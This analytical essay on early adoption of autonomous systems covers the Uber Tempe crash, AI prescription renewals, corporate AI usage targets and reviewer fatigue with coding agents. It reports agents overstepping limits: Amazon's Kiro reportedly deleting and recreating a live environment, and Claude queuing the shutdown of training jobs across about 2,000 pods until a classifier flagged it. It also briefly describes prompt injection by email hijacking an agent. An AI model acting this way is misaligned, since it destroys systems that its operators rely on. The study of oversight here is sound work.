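Adopters can also be eager to take risks that fall largely on others. In December 2016 Uber moved self-driving test cars from San Francisco to Arizona after California revoked their registrations because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed Uber. A developer that dislikes one state's rules can often go to another, so the most permissive state strongly influences where testing takes place.

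NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how few requirements Arizona placed on companies testing automated cars. A 2015 executive order let companies test the cars with or without a person inside, and did not require them to apply for permission. Its only rule about operating the system was that someone, in the car or elsewhere, should direct the car's movement if necessary.

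A second order, on 1 March 2018, required companies that tested cars with nobody inside to confirm in writing that the cars met federal standards or had an exemption, were registered and insured, and could reach a reasonably safe state if their automation failed. But the state's transportation department had no procedure for checking these statements, and companies with an operator in the car did not have to submit one. Later that month, an Uber test car with an operator on board killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

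Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 other companies could still test in the state just as Uber had. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash, criticised the state for failing to act afterwards, and recommended that it require developers to apply before testing.

Stricter rules did not necessarily drive developers away. California required trained operators, prior testing in controlled conditions, and reports of crashes and of how often the automation disengaged, yet by January 2019 it had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator. Pennsylvania introduced a voluntary application process after the Tempe crash, and all six companies testing there applied. The state asked each for more information before granting a permit.

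These comparisons show that Arizona could have asked for more, but not why it didn't. Its officials may have overrated the cars, or they may have understood the risk and wanted the investment. An elected government can accept some risks on behalf of its residents, as when it sets speed limits. But a person crossing the road in Tempe had not personally agreed to take part in a test and had no practical way to avoid it.

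### Tesla's customers and OpenClaw's users

In October 2020 Tesla began letting a small group of owners test an unfinished version of its Full Self-Driving software on public roads. The software could steer and brake in city traffic, but the owner had to keep watching and take over when it made a mistake. From 2021 other owners could request the software, and Tesla gave it first to those with high scores for careful driving.

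This precaution made sense, but it meant that the early results came from unusually careful drivers, just as the results for artery surgery came from unusually good hospitals. Less careful owners would probably catch fewer of the software's errors. In February 2023 Tesla recalled the software and issued an update because federal regulators were concerned that it could break traffic laws, for example by not stopping completely at stop signs. Such errors could also endanger cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers, who, unlike the owners, had not agreed to test unfinished software.

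People needed even less permission to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly in early 2026. They install it on their own computers and can let it read their email, send messages, open files and run commands. Each user can decide alone how much access to give it. If 100,000 people made that decision and one in 1,000 seriously misjudged the danger, 100 computers would be badly exposed.

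A user can accept the risk to her own files, but her inbox also contains other people's messages. The indirect prompt injection that Rehberger described is a particular danger for an agent that reads her email, because anyone can email her. An attacker who took control of the agent could write to her colleagues in her name. If she used it at work, her employer would bear some of the risk too, perhaps without knowing she had installed it.

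### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah set narrower limits when it allowed an AI system to renew prescriptions. In January 2026 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy approved a 12-month pilot by the start-up Doctronic (Deseret News, 2026). The office regards such renewals as routine administrative work that slows clinics down. According to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the aim is to reduce that work while keeping the same standards of safety and quality.

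The system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that physicians review the system's output for the first 250 patients. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* says that the AI can renew only drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, and that each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The pilot also excludes high-risk drugs, and the system passes uncertain cases to clinicians, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026).

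Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when doctors were still checking the AI's work. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. They therefore disagreed with six or seven proposed renewals per 100 requests. Doctronic had earlier claimed that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time, but that figure is for a different task and is not directly comparable.

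How worrying the disagreements are depends on the reasons for them. A physician might reject a renewal because the drug had become dangerous for the patient, or merely because a routine blood test was overdue. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the company was in effect assessing itself. The state has since started an independent review.

Even if none of the first 250 patients received a dangerous renewal, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent by the 3/n rule, or 1,200 in every 100,000 patients. The people who sign up for an AI service may also have simpler medical needs than those who prefer to see a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing health records, which could reveal a recent diagnosis the patient forgot to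 mention.

In Utah, unlike in Tempe, the people most exposed to the system's mistakes are the patients who use it. Some may have little choice, however, because the pilot is partly a response to provider shortages and the cost of care. A patient who would otherwise run out of medicine may reasonably accept a risk that someone with a regular doctor would refuse. But she can't judge that risk without knowing how often the system makes mistakes, which the pilot is meant to measure.

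### The case for going first

Somebody has to use a new system outside the laboratory first, and others learn from what happens. Waymo's driverless taxi service began in Phoenix, Arizona, the state whose rules the NTSB criticised, and its record is now some of the best evidence that driverless cars can reduce injuries. Allcott likewise does not blame Opower's early partners, because he considers it reasonable to begin with the most responsive customers when nobody is sure a programme will work.

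Early adopters can also be the best informed. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the participants with the most AI background followed the AI's suggestions least often. A programmer who tries OpenClaw on a spare computer with an empty email account may understand its weaknesses better than a critic who has never used it and report faults in time for others to avoid them.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing from history that many people made progress by acting against the wishes of their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same objection to their own proposal, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access would probably have voted against it. In reply, they suggest that unilateral successes may be more memorable than failures. They also argue that if past societies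 were far too hostile to dissent, some excess of unilateral action could have done good by offsetting that hostility.

This defence is stronger for an autonomous system when its users can stop in time and others learn from their mistakes. California's testing rules required companies to report crashes and disengagements, and Utah published its early results even though they fell short of full agreement. Arizona let Uber use its roads without asking for an application or a safety plan, so it took on the risk of early adoption without ensuring that it would learn much from the testing.

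Some of the best-informed organisations may be ones that considered a system and turned it down, and they don't appear in a supplier's list of satisfied customers. A hospital thinking of buying the dosing system could ask the supplier which hospitals had declined it, and ask those hospitals why.

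## How adoption targets move AI agents into consequential work

Company leaders' enthusiasm for AI can become pressure on their employees. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: the e-commerce company Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI coding tools. Such demands affect safety most when the tools are AI agents, which act on other systems themselves, for example by changing code, sending messages or editing records.

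### From a promise to a permission

Suppose the head of a software company promises investors that AI will double the company's output within a year. The benefit will take months to measure, so managers track engineers' weekly AI use, set a target and publish a ranking. One engineer near the bottom makes her agent ask for approval before it changes the live service. Checking a change properly takes ten minutes and she has two hours a day for it, so she can approve 12 changes a day, but the agent could produce 24. To keep up, she would have to halve the time she spends on each change or leave half of them unchecked. She gives the agent standing permission to make changes, and her ranking improves.

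The engineer's manager would probably have refused if asked to let an agent change the live service without approval. Nobody asked him, because the permission was a setting on her own account. Changing it was a deployment decision, but nobody had assessed the risk. Rasmussen's model predicts this kind of drift, because the change saved her effort and looked like progress to her managers.

The evidence for the separate steps is stronger than the evidence for the whole sequence. Employers can raise the use of AI, and some employees inflate their scores. It is much harder to show that a target led somebody to grant a dangerous permission.

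### Why usage is a poor measure

Companies often measure AI use in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. Token counts don't measure what a company gains. An agent that breaks something and spends all night repairing it uses more tokens than one that does the job correctly the first time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending per developer on one coding tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while the number of code changes per developer rose only about 1.7-fold.

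Usage figures are even less informative about safety. An engineer whose agent drafts tests that she reads herself may use as many tokens as a colleague whose agent edits customer records without supervision. Only the second agent can do serious damage, but a ranking by tokens would rate the two engineers equally.

Voluntary use of a tool is some evidence that it helps, because people tend to keep using tools that help them. An adoption target makes that evidence much weaker by giving people another reason to use the tool. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

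### Employer encouragement in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, show how much an employer can raise the use of AI through encouragement, without ranking anyone. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Among similar workers in the same occupation, 83 per cent had used a chatbot for work if their employer encouraged it, compared with 47 per cent if it did not. Daily use was 21 per cent with encouragement and 8 per cent without it.

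Employers chose their own policies, so some may have encouraged chatbots because their staff were already keen. Humlum and Vestergaard got similar results when they adjusted for firms' age, size and productivity and for the tasks each worker did. Firms' observable characteristics also explained very little of the difference in policy within an occupation. Both findings make it more likely that encouragement had a real effect, though an enthusiastic team or manager could still account for part of the gap.

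The benefits were much smaller than the rise in use. Users reported saving an average of 2.8 per cent of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a revised version of the paper, found that 93 per cent of workers had used chatbots where employers combined encouragement with training and a company chatbot. Yet it ruled out average effects on earnings or recorded hours larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's launch. Workers whose employers encouraged chatbots did report larger benefits, so use and benefit were related, but a company that counted only users would have greatly overestimated its gains.

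The Danish results show that employers can change how many people use AI, but because they concern chatbots rather than agents, they do not show that encouragement makes people careless about what they let AI do. A teacher who asks a chatbot for a lesson plan can read it before using it, whereas an agent may have acted before anyone looks.

### A mandate to double output

The company in He and colleagues' study sells software to businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague usually reviews before the engineer merges it into the shared version.

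He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent on adoption and kept growing as developers used AI more. Their main estimate, which also removes company-wide changes, is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it.

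The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total, which suggests that engineers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The share of pull requests that they merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share of changes they later had to undo did not rise. These results are evidence against the simple claim that pressure to use AI fills a company's products with bad code.

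The main change was in how the company checked the code. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold from the early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically.

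AI therefore took on a second, more consequential job. The chief technology officer had asked for help producing code, and within a year AI was also helping to decide whether code was good enough to use. The count of merged pull requests did not capture this change. The growth in volume and the fall in human review together imply that about nine times as many changes as before went without any human review.

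He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out some harm to it. Engineers undo a change only after noticing a problem, so counting undone changes misses hidden faults and code that will be hard to maintain. Even if the fault rate stays steady, making more changes produces more faults in total. If one change in 100 caused an outage, a company that went from 100 changes to 310 would expect about three outages instead of one.

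People were no less likely to review pull requests labelled as AI-written than others by the same author in the same month, so the decline was not specific to AI-written code. In a sample of open-source projects covering 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a typical gap of 8 percentage points in human review between AI-assisted and other changes, but the gap disappeared after weighting the data by contributor.

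The company was an unusually favourable place to try AI, with unlimited tools and many new projects, and an error in its products is unlikely to kill anyone. Its results are weak evidence of what the same mandate would do at a hospital or a power company.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down after engineers used the company's coding agent, Kiro. The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, relying on four unnamed people, and The Decoder summarised their account. Amazon published a rebuttal, and the two sides agree on less than the headlines suggested.

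| Point | Amazon | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions | A system that customers used |
| Duration | "Brief" | 13 hours |
| Kiro's part | A "coincidence", since any tool or manual action could cause the same problem | It chose to "delete and recreate the environment" |
| Cause | A misconfigured role gave an engineer broader permissions than expected | Engineers let the agent work "without intervention" |
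| Second outage | "Entirely false" that another event affected AWS | One involving another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer |

Amazon confirms that there was an outage and that an AI tool was involved. The claims about the outage's duration, Kiro's choice to delete the environment and the second outage come from the unnamed sources. Amazon wrote an internal report on the December outage, but TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the company never published it, so outsiders cannot check either account against it.

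The Decoder reported that Amazon called the cause "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It can be both, because permissions determine how much an agent can do on its own. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default. If so, somebody had either changed that setting or approved the action, but Amazon did not say which in its statement. The company is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but it is unknown whether an engineer would have chosen to.

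After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This suggests that some engineers could previously get such access, for themselves or an agent, without a colleague checking. That fits the last step of the sequence, in which an agent has permissions that nobody would have granted on the merits. However, people also misconfigure access when they are under no pressure.

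The link to a usage target is weaker still. Amazon wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, but it did not mention a target in its statement on the outage. The same article dates the tracking of tokens on internal leaderboards to 2026, too late to explain the December outage. The weekly target may have encouraged engineers to use Kiro, but that is an inference.

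A similar dispute arose in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents seen by journalists had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone removed the reference before the meeting the documents were written for. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. Whoever removed the reference may have been correcting a mistake or hiding an embarrassing finding.

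### Padding the score

There is better evidence that Amazon's rankings changed behaviour. Employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were using MeshClaw, an internal tool for building agents, to run unnecessary tasks and raise their token counts. Agents built with it can sort email or trigger code releases. One employee complained of "so much pressure to use these tools". Amazon said the figures did not affect performance reviews, but another employee said managers were looking at them.

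A separate leaderboard, KiroRank, scored employees on their use of Kiro. Amazon withdrew it after some employees set agents to work on pointless tasks, and a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI* reports that a group of employees had built the leaderboard informally. Employees who enjoy competing can put pressure on their colleagues without any executive asking them to.

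The reported damage was wasted money, not an accident. But a pointless task has no benefit that could justify even a small risk. If an agent doing such a task can release code, the company risks mistakes just to raise a score.

According to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, Amazon replaced raw token counts with "normalized deployments", which count useful AI-generated code. The new metric is closer to measuring benefit, but it gives teams a reason to put more AI-written code into service, which they could do by checking less of it. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reported that Amazon warned engineers in October 2026 against treating token use and other AI metrics as performance targets. The metrics still count, however, according to Human Resources Director's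 *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026).

### Surveys of companies that use agents

In July 2026 the Harris Poll surveyed 685 chief information officers, the executives who run companies' computer systems, in eight countries. Dataiku, which commissioned the survey, sells software for managing AI and benefits if companies worry about their agents. Wprost's *„AI-Agent sprawl”* reports that 87 per cent said their chief executive had told them their job depended on AI results. 84 per cent said employees were creating agents faster than IT departments could manage them.

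According to Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge*, 31 per cent of the executives surveyed reported an incident in which an agent had violated the company's policy or intentions and affected customers, finances, compliance or operations. Another 48 per cent had caught such an incident before it did harm. The agents had stayed within their technical limits, but those limits allowed behaviour the company did not want. Only 10 per cent of the executives could reliably find and contain a misbehaving agent within two hours.

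The poll does not show that pressure caused these incidents. In the United Arab Emirates, 93 per cent of the executives said their job depended on AI results, which was above the average. But only 18 per cent reported an incident with an actual impact, the lowest share of any country, compared with 53 per cent in Britain. Companies in the Emirates may be better at catching errors, or their executives may be less willing to admit them.

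Other surveys suggest that many companies limit what their agents can do. Infosys, an Indian IT services company, and HfS Research surveyed 500 large organisations. Almost 60 per cent said that even their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12 per cent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026). Fortune (2025) described a survey of more than 600 technology leaders by Harvard Business Review and Workato, which sells software for connecting business systems. Only 6 per cent fully trusted agents to run core business processes from end to end, and 43 per cent trusted them only with routine tasks. Even so, 86 per cent expected their company to invest more in agents over the next two years.

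These findings are compatible with the Harris Poll because it counted companies with at least one incident, while the others asked what most agents do or how far executives trust them. Two-thirds of the executives in the Harris Poll thought their company had more than 50 agents. If every company had 50 and the agents failed independently, a 0.7 per cent chance of a harmful incident per agent would give 31 per cent of companies at least one, so nearly all the agents could be doing simple work without trouble.

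The limits may also be loosening. PYMNTS (2026) reported that nearly all the companies it surveyed in August 2025 refused to give agents meaningful authority, but that by November nearly 40 per cent of product leaders were willing to allow some autonomous access. The November survey covered only 60 executives, all at American companies with revenues of at least $1 billion, and the figure measures willingness to grant access rather than access actually granted. PYMNTS attributed the shift to a growing belief that inaction is worse than a loss of control. If so, concern about delay, rather than evidence that agents were safer, made these companies readier to accept the risk.

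## How pressure reaches the person who supervises the system

An organisation that deploys a system despite doubts about its safety often assigns someone to watch it, as the hypothetical hospital did with its overstretched night nurses. This lets managers meet their deadline and leaves the remaining risk with an operator who had no say in the decision. Whether the arrangement protects anyone depends on how well people can supervise a machine that usually works.

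### Why rare failures are hard to catch

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then rely on a person to notice when the automation fails. Even a motivated person can stay attentive for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Operators also lose their manual skills without practice, but taking over from a failing machine may demand more skill than ordinary work.

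Automation complacency occurs when a person monitors an automated system less closely after seeing it work reliably. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. They found it in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants, and notes that people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails.

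Operators can sensibly check a system that fails once a year less often than one that fails every day. But they get little feedback on how much checking is enough. A reliable system usually runs for an hour without trouble whether or not they watch it, so they come to believe from experience that looking away is safe.

An operator who rarely sees errors may catch a smaller share of them, which can cancel much of the benefit of better automation. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error on one trip in 100 and its operator catches 90 per cent of the errors, so that one trip in 1,000 ends in an accident. Engineers then improve the car until it errs on only one trip in 1,000, but the operator now catches only 30 per cent of the errors. Accidents fall by just 30 per cent, to 0.7 per 1,000 trips, although the car errs a tenth as often. If management then gives the operator so many other duties that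 she catches nothing, the accident rate returns to one in 1,000.

### How management makes supervision harder

Managers under pressure to cut costs can lengthen shifts, add other duties, or give each person more systems to watch or more work to check. At the software company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer ended up with about twice as many code changes to review as before. Sometimes the system's design leaves too little time, as it did for Patriot missile crews who had only seconds to overrule their system.

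The savings from such changes appear in the accounts at once, but the loss of attention usually goes unrecorded, because while nothing goes wrong, an inattentive operator's record looks the same as an alert one's. Managers can check for it by observing operators or inserting test failures, but both cost money, and the results could force them to undo the changes.

### The Tempe crash

Uber's test programme in Arizona shows these problems. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its cars, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself along a road in Tempe at about 45 miles per hour, the speed limit, while Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

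The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did next.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Its prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
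| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, so the software suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for this and they told investigators that they routinely encountered it.

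Uber deliberately included the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. In an emergency, the software paused while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, which was no longer possible. By a rough calculation, braking at the software's maximum force from 1.2 seconds before the impact would have slowed the car from 39 miles per hour to below 20 by the time it hit Herzberg. But the software could not have braked that abruptly because it also limited how quickly the braking force could build up.

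The Volvo came with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's self-driving system, because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them, often because the slower car gave her time to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. But an independent British laboratory, Thatcham Research, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

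With the Volvo's braking off and the software's braking suppressed, Herzberg's safety depended on Vasquez, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez had spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, who died at the scene. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

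Vasquez had driven the route 73 times with the automation on. By the 3/n rule, 73 trips without a crash are compatible with a crash risk of up to 4 per cent per trip, but they probably made the car seem safe to her. Uber's fleet had covered the same route about 50,000 times, though any trips before the autumn of 2017 had two people in the car.

### Uber's removal of the second operator

Before September 2017, Uber's test cars had two operators. One watched the road while the other, in the passenger seat, recorded anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to one person, after fitting a tablet that made recording simpler. The company told investigators that this was an operational decision that let it increase the number of test cars. The same number of operators could in principle run up to twice as many cars.

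The second operator's official task was to take notes, but she could also warn her colleague of hazards, and her presence would have made it harder for her colleague to watch television. After the change to a single operator, the remaining one occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The NTSB concluded that the tablet made the task less complex but that removing the second operator increased the demands on the first and took away a layer of protection.

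Uber was also poorly equipped to tell whether one operator was enough. Its self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose only job was safety. The head of operations acted as safety manager without experience in safety management, so he was responsible for both running the tests and judging their risk.

Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors seldom watched the videos, and usually only because someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy called for dismissal. With so few checks, the true number could have been much higher. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had watched Vasquez's videos before the crash, and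 the company had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB's vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, argued in a separate statement that Uber itself had become complacent and dropped the observer because everything was going so well. That is his interpretation. Uber's stated reasons were the simpler recording task and the larger fleet. The investigation shows that Uber wanted to test more cars, but not how strongly deadlines or rivals influenced the decision. Long shifts were not to blame in this case. Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving, but Vasquez had driven for only about 45 minutes that evening, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

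Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere the day after the crash. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Two people again sat in each car, and a camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It also removed the one-second pause and made the software remember an object's earlier positions. It changed its own radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the brakes so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. A new safety department, independent of the development team, took over operator training, and any employee could now ask for testing to stop.

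In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 detected Herzberg correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. Uber's engineers knew which case the software had to handle, so this result is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one. The other changes would help with unfamiliar cases too, because an attentive operator can respond to hazards the programmers didn't foresee.

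### Who was responsible?

The NTSB, which doesn't determine legal fault, concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, which it thought drugs might have influenced.

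Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and only Vasquez faced criminal charges. They charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, which adds that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

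The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over the system's behaviour. Vasquez did not write the software, switch off Volvo's braking or decide that operators should work alone. Her lawyer told the court that a crash was inevitable once Uber had put her in the car without a colleague.

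The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Uber had forbidden operators to use phones and had dismissed people for it. The show had also begun streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so she had not simply drifted into inattention after a long, dull drive. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another phone. Even if that was true, she was not watching the road. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect a backup driver to respond instantly. Vasquez did not need to, because an attentive driver would have had a few seconds to respond.

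Elish's concept therefore fits Vasquez only in part. She had little control over her working conditions, but she largely controlled whether she watched the road, and she broke a clear and reasonable rule. She is responsible for that, but Uber is no less responsible as a result, because a company that keeps finding its operators on their phones can expect more of them to use their phones.

Uber's part in the crash matters more than Vasquez's for preventing the next one. Another operator would have faced the same temptation, with the same rare checks and the same suppressed braking. Volvo's emergency braking might have saved Herzberg even with Vasquez on her phone. Punishing an operator may discourage others from using their phones, but it does not increase the company's share of an accident's cost, so it gives managers little reason to restore a second operator.

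### How often people approve an AI agent's actions

Software engineers who supervise AI agents face a similar task, usually with less at stake. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

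Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Sixty-two per cent of users have at some point switched off the permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

A careful reviewer can approve almost every request. If 999 requests in 1,000 were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of all requests. The share of dangerous requests that people stop is a better measure of care, and Anthropic commissioned an experiment to measure it. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a study. They knew it was about coding but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request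 with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated classifier, a program that judges whether an action is safe, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped six of the 116 that the classifier missed. Adding these human reviewers would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

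In August 2026 Anthropic announced that the classifier would replace manual approval by default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans. This was a deployment decision because it removed a human check. Unlike Metrorail's managers, Anthropic first measured how well the old check and its replacement worked.

However, the company published these results to justify a change that it had a commercial reason to make. Among its business customers who adopted the automatic mode, users completed about 25 per cent more pull requests. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. People who click quickly may reach 50 requests sooner than careful people, which could explain part of the decline over a session. Anthropic also compared the classifier with people answering a long stream of mostly trivial requests. People might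 do better if the agent asked them less often and only about important actions. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they do look when there is something substantial to judge, though many of these rejections may be unrelated to safety.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the automatic ones. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who approved manually may have been doing different work.

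### Complacency or earned trust?

An earlier Anthropic study examined how people's habits change with experience. Blockchain News reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who have used it 750 times do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

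Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* gives a favourable reading, in which experienced users have stopped checking every step and now intervene when something looks wrong. The study, as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes a "steady accumulation of trust" and suggests that people give models less freedom in practice than the models could handle. It also offers a simpler explanation for part of the shift, which is that manual approval was the default, and some people may always have wanted the agent to be more independent and changed the setting once they knew the product.

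The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. Once users switch off step-by-step approval, they can no longer refuse a bad action and can only interrupt it. Some of the increase may therefore come from users interrupting actions they would previously have refused, and some may come from longer or harder tasks. The people who reach 750 sessions are also a select group, since users who had very poor results with the agent might have stopped using it.

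Distinguishing earned trust from complacency requires knowing how many serious errors experienced users miss. The study of their habits doesn't measure this. The experiment with paid testers does, and its results point to complacency, but its participants may have been less careful than experienced engineers protecting their own code. The two findings are compatible, because a user can be right that an agent handles ordinary work well and still miss the one command in thousands that would destroy a database, just as Vasquez was right that the car usually drove itself without trouble.

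In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but they may have had little recent practice at reviewing, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

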